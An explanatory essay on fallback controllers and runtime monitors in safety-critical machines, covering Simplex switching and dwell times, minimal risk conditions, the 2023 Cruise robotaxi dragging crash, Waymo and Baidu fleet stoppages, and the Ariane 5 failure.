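Requiring both controllers to stay in charge for a minimum dwell time would be dangerous in a Simplex system. Once back in charge, the main controller would have to stay there for 1.15 seconds even if the monitor detected danger, and a rover moving at 4 metres per second would travel 4.6 metres in that time. Designers therefore apply the dwell time only to the fallback. In Branicky's example, the fallback must then stay in charge for 2.3 seconds to make up for growth under both controllers. This figure assumes that the main controller is stable, which nobody has verified.

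The monitor in the Simplex architecture also protects the machine by stopping the growing swings at the edge of the recoverable set. But the machine may reach that edge repeatedly, and a small model error or a late switch there is enough to cause an accident.

### When the dwell time must be learned

To calculate a dwell time, engineers need to know how the machine moves under each controller. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, ask what an algorithm can guarantee without this knowledge. In their example, a doctor moves a patient from one drug to the next without knowing how the patient will respond, and may do harm by changing too soon. They model each drug as a mode, a set of linear equations with unknown coefficients. The algorithm learns which mode comes next only after the previous switch. It decides when to switch and how to control the system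 until then.

Their safety condition concerns the average squared size of the state. From one switch to the next, this must shrink to a chosen fraction α of its earlier value, apart from a fixed allowance for noise. If the equations are known, it is enough to stay in a mode for

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η))

steps, and at least one. Here η is the smallest share of its energy-like function that the present controller removes in a step, leaving noise aside. The numbers ρ and χ measure how stretched the energy-like functions of the present and the next mode are, and both would be 10 for Branicky's controllers. With ρ = χ = 10, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the dwell time is 24 steps.

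If the equations are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from the measurements and adds small random changes to its commands to learn more. It computes a region that very probably contains the true coefficients, and derives the controller and the dwell time from that region. Until it has enough data about a mode, it uses a fallback controller already known to stabilise that mode. Chekan and colleagues prove that the safety condition then holds with probability at least 1 − 6δ, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses.

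While learning, the algorithm may stay in a mode longer than necessary, which raises the control cost. Over n switches, the extra cost compared with knowing the equations grows roughly as n^(3/4), so the average extra cost per switch halves when n rises sixteenfold. Malignant switches, as the paper calls them, are an exception. These are broadly switches into a mode with a higher control cost, and each can add a cost that does not shrink with experience.

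The theorem still assumes linear equations, a good first estimate of those equations, and a working fallback for every mode. It also limits only an average at the moments of switching, so the machine could still collide with a wall between switches. Since an emergency takeover cannot wait for a dwell time to end, a Simplex designer could use the result only to time the return to the main controller.

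### Why early designs never switched back

In the original Simplex designs, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the main controller. This suited Sha's purpose, which was to test software upgrades on a running plant. A new version that had just issued a dangerous command was probably faulty and had not been fixed since. Switching only once also prevents the system from oscillating between the two controllers. But a rover left on its fallback after the first obstacle may never reach its target.

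A rule for switching back must at least avoid returning control to the main controller in a state where the monitor would immediately take it away again. If it does only that, the machine can flip between controllers every few cycles at the boundary, so the rule has to be stricter. One earlier design returned control only if the machine would stay safe for two more steps no matter what any controller did. Phan and colleagues consider this too cautious because it ignores what the main controller would do.

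### Neural Simplex

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control, and returns control to it automatically. The forward switching condition is the usual one, in which the fallback takes over if the network's next command would lead out of the recoverable set. The reverse switching condition has two versions. In one, the monitor simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if no takeover would occur in that time. In the other, it returns control once the machine is far enough from the boundary.

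The team used the distance version for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, from which it can stop within 20 centimetres. The rover must keep 20 centimetres away from obstacles, and the team adds 1 centimetre to allow for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 41 centimetres of an obstacle. The network regains control only at 81 centimetres or more. The rover needs five control cycles at top speed to cover the extra 40 centimetres, so the fallback cannot take over again in the next four cycles. A fallback that only braked would leave the rover stuck beside the obstacle, so this one stops, turns to a random safe heading and drives on until there is enough room for the network to regain control.

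While the fallback drives the rover, the network runs in shadow mode. In each cycle it proposes a command, and a simulation predicts where that command would have led. A command that would have triggered a takeover earns a penalty of 20,000, and one that would have reached the target earns a reward of 10,000. Any other command earns a penalty that increases slightly with the rover's distance from the target. The network never trains on the fallback's commands, because that would teach it to imitate a slower controller.

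A comparison on a simulated cart with a pole supports using penalties. Some networks learned only from safe commands that replaced their unrecoverable ones. In 1,000 test runs, every run of these networks ended in an unrecoverable command, while networks trained with penalties issued none. A network that learns only from safe replacements never learns what happens after a mistake.

The fallback took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs and drove for about 71,000 cycles in total, or some 16 seconds per affected run. The team then tested the network without a fallback from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and would have triggered a takeover in 100. After retraining, it reached the target in 970 and would have triggered a takeover in 8. Three million more steps of ordinary training, over 40 times as many as the retraining used, only reduced the takeovers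 to 78. The retraining was more efficient because it concentrated on situations where the network had failed.

The gains were even larger for the cart with a pole, where runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 976 in 1,000 to none, and for an artificial pancreas, where they fell from all 1,000 to none. The pancreas's fallback switches off the insulin pump, since a controller cannot take back a dose. The rover result is better evidence because the team had deliberately stopped the initial training of the other two networks early, which left much more to correct. However, the rover's obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, and its retrained network still needed the fallback in almost 1 per cent of runs.

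Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of reverse condition does not affect safety, since the monitor checks the next command whichever condition is used. This is true as long as the backup takes over immediately. If the takeover is delayed, each return to the main controller creates another risk of switching to the backup too late.

### Waiting for a fixed time or looking ahead

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) chose a dwell time, which is how long the fallback must keep control after each takeover, for an earlier version of their delivery robot. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each and recorded how long it took to settle within 10 centimetres of the path. They used the longest time, 12.45 seconds, as the dwell time. The fallback can still take over at any moment.

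The test track had sharp corners only 7.5 or 10 metres apart. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, so after a takeover at one corner the main controller had little time before the next corner. In simulation on this track, a badly trained main controller alone averaged 0.81 metres per second but strayed 2.75 metres from the path. The combined system stayed within 0.94 metres, meeting the robot's 1-metre limit, but averaged only 0.50 metres per second, compared with 0.49 for the fallback alone. The analysis had predicted a largest deviation of 0.68 metres, which was too low because the random paths did not include such sharp corners.

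In the 2026 version, the team replaced the timer with a measurement, so the main controller regains control when the robot is inside the small ellipsoid around the path that the team certified for the fallback. In simulations that used the same equations as the certification, recoveries took about 2.5 seconds on average and at most 4.5. The team argues that no dwell time is necessary inside the ellipsoid, because one energy-like function covers all switching there. But they proved only that the fallback reduces this function, not that the neural network does.

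A robot back on its path may still have the fault that drove it off. Neither a timer nor a measurement of position can detect this, whereas Luo and colleagues try to forecast it. They treat switching in both directions as a decision problem with the reward

α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision risk − α₃ × switching cost.

The switching penalty rises with the number of switches so far. It applies only to returning to the main controller, so it never discourages a takeover by the fallback. Takeover decisions use a neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, that quickly estimates the reward one step ahead. Return decisions use a planner that simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with changing weather, traffic and sensor faults. This takes about a second, which is acceptable because the fallback is driving meanwhile. Fixed rules also forbid a return at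 junctions and roundabouts and during lane changes.

The team tested five designs in the driving simulator CARLA, running each one 30 times on each of four tracks. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120 per design, in which the car failed to complete the track.

| Design | No camera fault | Permanent camera fault | Intermittent camera fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 32 | 72 | 34 |
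| Autopilot alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Switch to the autopilot only | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Both directions, one step ahead | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The autopilot failed every run on one suburban track, and the design that never switched back also failed there. A one-way switch thus leaves the machine with the weaknesses of its fallback, although this autopilot was not the verified controller that a Simplex design requires. Looking only one step ahead worked well without camera faults, but the car failed 21 runs under intermittent faults and 33 under a permanent one. With the planner, these failures fell to 3 and 6. Without faults, the planner also made fewer returns on every track, for example 2.4 per run instead of 4.5 in the city centre. On the motorway track, the median journey took 362 seconds, compared with 565 for the one-way switch.

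Dynamic Simplex has no safety proof, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that its data-driven part cannot be verified. Its takeover rule weighs speed against collision risk, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a real danger. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a verified condition for the takeover. Phan and colleagues' argument would then apply, and a poor forecast would waste time and cause extra switches but would not compromise safety, provided each new takeover still came in time.

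## Whether the fallback ends somewhere safe

A fallback that takes over in time must still bring the machine to a state it can stay in forever. The induction behind stored escape plans depends on this. The final states must form a set of safe states that is invariant under some simple holding controller. For the rover, these are the states in which it is stopped and clear of obstacles, and the holding controller keeps the brakes on.

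Whether a state passes this test depends on what the model includes. In a model with only position and speed, a hovering drone can hold its place for ever. If the model also includes battery charge, each second of hovering lowers the charge, and the drone eventually falls. Engineers can then ask only that the machine holds out until help comes:

H(x) > T_help,

where H(x) is the longest time the machine can safely stay put from state x, and T_help is the longest time that help may take. They can calculate H(x) from the design of the machine, but T_help depends on other people and on the traffic between them and the machine.

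### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

A system is fail-safe if it is safe once it stops working, and fail-operational if some of its functions continue after a fault. A parked car only needs to be fail-safe. Its parking brake holds without power, so the car stays where it is even if all its computers fail.

A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, because other drivers have to avoid it. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, and the next lane is full, the driver will hit it at about 20 metres per second. An automated car that is meant to reach the hard shoulder after a fault therefore needs brakes, fail-operational steering and enough fail-operational sensors to get there.

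An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it must be able to keep flying until it lands. Aviation regulators therefore limit how long a twin-engined airliner may need to reach an airport on one engine. If an aircraft is approved for 180-minute diversions, its route must stay within 180 minutes' single-engine flight of an airport where it could land.

A hovering drone is more like an aircraft in flight than a parked car, because it can't stay where it is indefinitely. If it has six minutes of charge left and needs one minute to descend, it can wait for instructions for at most five minutes. Then it has to land in a clear place, and it can safely cut its motors only after it is on the ground.

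Stopping is dangerous for a walking robot in mid-stride. Its weight may be outside the area its feet support, so it topples if it locks its joints, and its legs may buckle if it cuts the power. It needs working balance control for another step or two. Unless it is on a staircase, it can then sit or lie down, and it needs no power to stay there.

### The minimal risk condition

The car industry calls the final state the minimal risk condition. *J3016* (2021), SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. An automated system at level 3 of SAE's scale can ask a person to take over, but one at level 4 must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

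SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the vehicle must stop or how it gets there. According to an accompanying note, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or drive back to its depot, depending on the failure and the driving conditions. SAE also sets no limit on the risk that remains once the vehicle has stopped, and no minimum time for which it must be able to stay there.

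The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that the British standards body changed its definition of the term. In January 2020 BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June it described a stop that reduces the risk. The safety engineer Koopman adds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE excludes safety from the scope of its document.

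The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that the definition of a minimal risk condition can become circular. If the condition is whatever state the automated system can reach in the circumstances, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it. Such a system would count as level 4, although a car that stops in its lane when its driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3.

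To solve this, the Center separates the attainable condition, which this particular system can reach, from the expected condition, which a fully working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, the two are the same, because no system could do better than stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do. But the car could physically have reached the shoulder, so the system fails to meet the expected condition. Engineers would have to decide which parts belong to the automated system, and the Center admits that this is hard for a part such as a brake actuator.

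United Nations rules for automated driving, which use the term "mitigated risk condition", leave a similar gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, under proposed guidance the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The possible end states range from stopping in the lane to parking in the nearest spot. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (April 2026) noted that manufacturers do not have to report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The required reports would therefore not show how often a fallback works as designed but leaves a car somewhere dangerous.

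### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal, and oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

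Cruise hired a law firm to investigate the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman combined their published timelines. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Immediate braking would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands. |
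| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | The software enters a degraded mode and slows the car down. |
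| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet from its first stop. |

According to Cruise, Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop. The classification depended on where the software had last placed the woman, and she was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

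The car could have continued for up to 100 feet. According to Luu's published notes on the investigation, it stopped early because the software misdiagnosed the spinning wheel as a failed speed sensor. A crude check for mismatched wheel speeds limited the harm despite the wrong diagnosis. A side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

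Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so verifying each part against its specification might not have prevented the dragging. Koopman warns readers to treat both reports as the most favourable account possible, because Cruise wanted its permits back. But the facts that matter most here, the restart after a twentieth of a second and the wrong classification, are unfavourable to Cruise.

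### Why the car should have stayed where it was

At 1.78 seconds the car was standing on a city street with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour. Its brakes worked, so it could have stayed there. The fallback then moved the car again to pull over, which could have gained very little because the car was already in the outermost lane.

Moving was dangerous because the software had not determined what was under the car. It had braked for an unidentified obstacle, treating it as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, and had then lost track of it. Any movement could severely injure a person under the car, while staying still unnecessarily would only have delayed other drivers.

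Suppose a stationary car has a one in 100,000 chance each second of being hit from behind, and that such a crash would be as bad as dragging a person. Waiting a minute for remote staff to look then adds a 0.06 per cent risk of a crash, so waiting is better if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds about one in 1,700. After a collision with something that might be a pedestrian, that chance is surely far higher.

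Help was also close. Remote staff connected within about three seconds of the first stop, although their video was slightly delayed and they would have needed time to understand it. A bystander called emergency crews, who arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called for emergency help, so the company's own procedures had not secured the help that a waiting car depends on.

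Koopman concludes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to move at once because critics had attacked it for blocking traffic with its robotaxis.

Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, because a car that has stopped safely can still endanger others by delaying emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), a power cut in December 2025 left more than 1,500 of Waymo's robotaxis standing at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three hindered the emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found their route blocked.

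### Waiting uses up resources

A stopped car still drains its battery while its computers are on. Suppose an electric robotaxi has 10 kilowatt-hours left, its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2.5 kilowatts, and it needs 2 kilowatt-hours to reach a charger. It can wait for 3.2 hours and still get there. After four hours the battery is empty and the car needs a tow truck. The state that the monitor checks should therefore include battery charge as well as position and speed.

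This happened in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds tried to leave after fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge and dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), the company blamed severe congestion, the crowds and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while idling, and crews towed them. Waymo has not disclosed how many ran out.

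The cars ran out of charge because they were stuck in traffic, as were cars with human drivers. A fallback did not cause these failures, but the case is still relevant to fallbacks because a car that had stopped in an emergency would have drained its battery in the same way and waited just as long for help.

Cars that stop and wait can also prolong the wait by blocking the road. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber, a Waymo competitor, blamed stalled Waymos for blocking a few key roads in an email to the city's supervisors. Uber has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the president of the city's board of supervisors called the stalled cars only one of several causes. Even so, a car with a flat battery can block a tow truck sent for the car in front, because it cannot move aside.

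Many people in the area also lost their phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman says that a driverless car without a connection cannot get remote help. He puts the number of remote assistants at a few dozen, too few to free 100 cars at once. If 30 assistants each need ten minutes per car, the last of 100 cars gets help in the fourth round, after 30 minutes, even with perfect connections. T_help is much longer when a whole fleet needs help than when one car does, so engineers who measure it on ordinary days will set it too low.

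San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, responded by asking California to set standards for extraordinary conditions. He wants companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

### Choosing from a ranked list

If no single stopping place is always right, designers can rank several and have the software choose the best one available. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) bases the choice on the surroundings and the vehicle's condition. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for such hierarchies to cope with different kinds of damage. Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving*, match each triggering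 condition to a suitable manoeuvre.

The better places on such a list demand more from a damaged car.

| Final state | What must still work | What the software must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the lane | Brakes | Whether the traffic behind can stop or go round |
| Stopped on the shoulder | Brakes, steering, sensors on that side | Whether the shoulder is wide enough and clear, and whether anyone is under or beside the car |
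| Parked off the road | Nearly everything, for several minutes | The route, the traffic and a free space |

A list of fallback manoeuvres helps when the fault is easy to identify. A car with a broken driveshaft needs a different response from one with a failing camera, so a single fixed manoeuvre would be wrong for one of them.

But choosing among fallbacks takes the kind of judgement that a simple fallback was meant to avoid. If a neural network has to recognise the situation before the right fallback can start, safety depends on the neural network again. Cruise's software already had a short ranked list of reasonable fallbacks, with an emergency stop for frontal impacts and a pullover for side impacts, but it chose the wrong one.

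An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Out of 100 emergencies, five follow a collision, and in one of those five a person is trapped under the car. Needlessly blocking a city street counts as 1 unit of harm, needlessly blocking a motorway lane as 20, and dragging a trapped person as 50. The software misses a trapped person half the time and wrongly keeps the car where it is in 1 per cent of the other cases. The table gives the total harm over the 100 emergencies.

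| Rule | City street | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | 99 | 1,980 |
| Always pull over | 50 | 50 |
| Pull over unless the software detects a trapped person | 26 | 45 |
| Stay put after any collision until remote staff have looked, otherwise pull over | 4 | 80 |

On the city street, letting the software choose halves the harm compared with always pulling over, even though its choices are mediocre. Koopman's simple rule does far better because it only requires knowing that a collision has occurred. Cruise's software detected the collision and was wrong only about its direction. On the motorway, the simple rule does worse than always pulling over because four of the five waits are needless and each is dangerous. Letting the software choose also makes safety harder to prove, which the averages don't show. The proof has to cover the software's errors, and because the software is wrong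 in half the cases where someone is trapped, little can be proved.

Designers can make the choice easier by settling part of it early. The type of road and the width of the shoulder are known before anything goes wrong, so the car can store the right response for each stretch while all its sensors still work. Sinha and colleagues' drone similarly planned its landing before it crossed the road. The car cannot store in advance what will be under it after a crash, because that depends on the crash. Stored facts can also be wrong, as Cruise's map was about the outermost lane.

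The list also needs a last entry for when the software can no longer select from it. SAE calls this the failure mitigation strategy. If an event incapacitates the automated driving system, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its current path. That function can be simple enough to verify, but it will stop the car in a motorway lane if the car is in one.

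## What can block the switch or disable the fallback

A fallback needs working brakes, a working computer and sometimes a remote employee who answers. The event that makes the fallback necessary may also make these unavailable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a voltage spike can crash the main controller's computer and the monitor's computer at once.

### How much independence is worth

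Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. For a fallback, this means that

P(fallback fails | rescue needed) = P(fallback fails).

The left side is the probability that the fallback fails in an emergency, and the right side is the probability that it fails at any given moment, emergency or not.

Suppose a machine needs rescue with a probability of 0.01 per hour, and its fallback fails once in 1,000 calls. If the two are independent, the risk of an emergency without a rescue is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the events that call for a rescue also disable the fallback. The risk becomes

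0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005 per hour,

or about once in 2,000 hours, some fifty times higher.

A more reliable fallback hardly helps in this situation. If engineers improve it so that it fails only once in 10,000 calls, the risk is still about 0.0005 per hour. If they instead reduce the share of events that disable the fallback from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk falls to about 0.00011 per hour.

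Routine tests do not show how often an emergency would disable the fallback. An engineer who switches a healthy machine to its fallback 1,000 times learns only how often the fallback fails when the machine is healthy. To show from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one emergency in 1,000 disables the fallback, engineers would need about 3,000 emergencies in a row without such a failure. At 0.01 emergencies per hour, that would take about 300,000 hours of operation. It is usually quicker to look for what the main controller and the fallback share.

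### Two copies of the same software

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket measured its orientation and movement with two inertial reference systems that had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the flight computer while the other ran on standby. If the active unit failed, the computer was supposed to switch to the standby.

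The fault was in a routine that aligns the units while the rocket is on the ground. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly resume a countdown after a late hold. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it because they did not want to change software that worked. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

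The standby unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after ignition began, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

Both units had working hardware, but the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error. The engineers had planned only for random hardware faults, for which shutting down makes sense because the other unit is probably healthy. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of a random fault during a flight, both fail on about one flight in a million. But an error that the flight path triggers in one unit will also occur in the other, identical unit.

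The Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, lists "no processor shutdown" among the corrections to the units. The Board also wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct, which is how a Simplex design treats its main controller.

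A Simplex fallback is better protected against this kind of failure than the Ariane standby was, because it runs different and simpler code. It would not have needed an alignment routine for a countdown. But different code does not help if both programs are based on the same wrong assumption. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. They had also found seven variables that could cause a conversion error, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They believed the other three could not grow too large. Two separate teams using that specification might both have reached the same conclusion.

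A test with Ariane 5's flight path would have revealed the error. The engineers tested the units thoroughly, but never with that path. In simulations of the complete flight, they replaced the units with software models. After the accident, investigators ran the units' real software with the real flight path, and it failed in the same way.

### One computer for both controllers

If engineers run a Simplex system as ordinary software, the main controller, the monitor and the fallback may share one operating system and one processor. If they do, an operating system freeze also stops the fallback, even if its code has been proved correct.

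Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, moved the safety functions into dedicated hardware, out of reach of these faults. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The design withstood faults deliberately injected into both the control software and the operating system. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, verified the switching logic for an industrial machine using model checking, an automatic search through a design's possible states, and then generated the circuit description from that logic.

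Separate hardware adds weight and uses power that small robots can seldom spare. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore separated the neural network from the monitor and fallback on a single chip, using a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides its processors, memory and ports between several operating systems. The network runs under Linux on one side, and the monitor and fallback run on the other, which also controls the motors. The network can only send proposed commands across, and if they arrive late, the monitor can switch to the fallback.

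The team first tested the design on a pendulum with a control cycle of 4 milliseconds. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the fallback took over and steadied it. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds less than the cycle. A slightly slower network would sometimes miss the deadline. This would not endanger the pendulum, but the fallback would take over more often.

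Limited computing time weakened the monitor. It checks only the pendulum's present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires it to predict the next one. They left out the prediction to save computing time and because the set of states they had certified as recoverable was much smaller than the true set. The pendulum never became unrecoverable in their experiments, but without the prediction the design lacks the proof that justifies a Simplex system.

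The second test used a rover that drove along corridors at up to 1 metre per second. A laser scanner measured the distance to the walls ten times a second, and the monitor limited the rover's speed or stopped it when the rover came too close. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one 0.1-second cycle. The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the monitor slowed it down where necessary, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

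Nesti and colleagues concede that their test may not count as a proper cyberattack, since the attacker used an input that they had built in for the purpose. The test shows that the monitor can restrain bad commands, but crashing or taking over the Linux side would have tested the separation better. The two sides of the rover also share a chip, a laser scanner for steering, and a version of Linux, though the safe side has a reduced copy without internet access. A failure of any of these could disable the network and the fallback together.

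### Damage to the machine

Running the two controllers on separate computers does not help if the machine they both drive is damaged. If a rover loses half its braking, the fallback's software is intact, but, as with the rover in the rain, the monitor still uses the recoverable set of an undamaged rover and switches too late.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, designed a fallback for machines whose behaviour changes because of damage. They write the machine's motion as

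dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f.

The matrices A and B describe the undamaged machine, and f stands for everything the model leaves out, including the effects of damage. An additional monitor calculates a smoothed estimate of f from the measured motion and the commands. This estimate is provably equally accurate whatever the main controller commands, so faulty software cannot hide physical damage.

The fallback takes over if the estimate grows larger than an undamaged machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave the recoverable set. One version of the fallback then uses the command

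u = Kx − σ,

where Kx is an ordinary stabilising command and σ is the estimate of f. Subtracting σ cancels most of the disturbance. Because the cancellation is imperfect, the damaged machine follows the path of an ideal, undamaged one only to within a distance ε. The team makes the recoverable set smaller by that distance, so that the machine stays within its limits even after damage.

The team tested the method in simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, with damage that made the disturbance about three times as strong. In 5,000 runs, the new monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of cases. It missed a very rapid disturbance because the smoothing filtered out the signal, and it cannot detect software faults because it measures only physical changes. The usual check of the recoverable set still works in both cases, but later. In one run, the main controller began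 to send random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the fallback took over at 0.56 seconds. Two kinds of physical damage followed, and the aircraft remained within its limits.

These simulations favoured the method because the disturbance acted on the aircraft in the same way as the elevator, the control surface that the fallback moves. The fallback could therefore cancel it directly. The proof also requires engineers to know in advance how large the effects of damage can be.

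Above all, Wang and colleagues assume that every sensor and actuator (a part that carries out commands, such as a motor or brake) still works. Their theorem could cover a worn wheel with more friction, but not the rover with half its braking, because a controller cannot make up for force the brakes can no longer produce. That rover needs a second, independent brake. If the second brake is weaker, engineers must also certify a smaller recoverable set for it, and the monitor must switch early enough for the weaker brake to work.

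### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A fallback that relies on people can fail when too many machines need help at once, even if no part breaks. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a surge in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting for answers in streets that were already congested.

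Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. On an ordinary day, one car's request hardly affects how long the next car waits, but the blackout both triggered the requests for help and delayed the responses.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 20 employees each handle two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 30 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost at once. At 60 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an employee. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the delay is fifteen minutes. If requests then fall back to 30 a minute, the employees need another hour to clear the backlog.

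The company could hire ten more employees, who would be idle on most days, or the cars could ask for help less often. Waymo chose the second option and is giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the invented example, cutting requests by a third would stop the backlog from growing. But the software then makes more decisions without a human check, in conditions where Waymo previously thought one worthwhile.

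Waymo does not say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, only that answers were late "in some cases".

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith offered three explanations, labelled as speculation, for why the cars appeared to stop in junctions and active traffic lanes. The power cut may have disrupted wireless connections, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best fits the third explanation and does not mention the other two. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If employees answer requests in the order they arrive, the car at the front of a jam may have a long wait while the cars behind it receive instructions they cannot carry out.

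### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They said that nobody was hurt and that the likely cause was a "system failure", which they were still investigating. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were affected. The officer added that the doors opened but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

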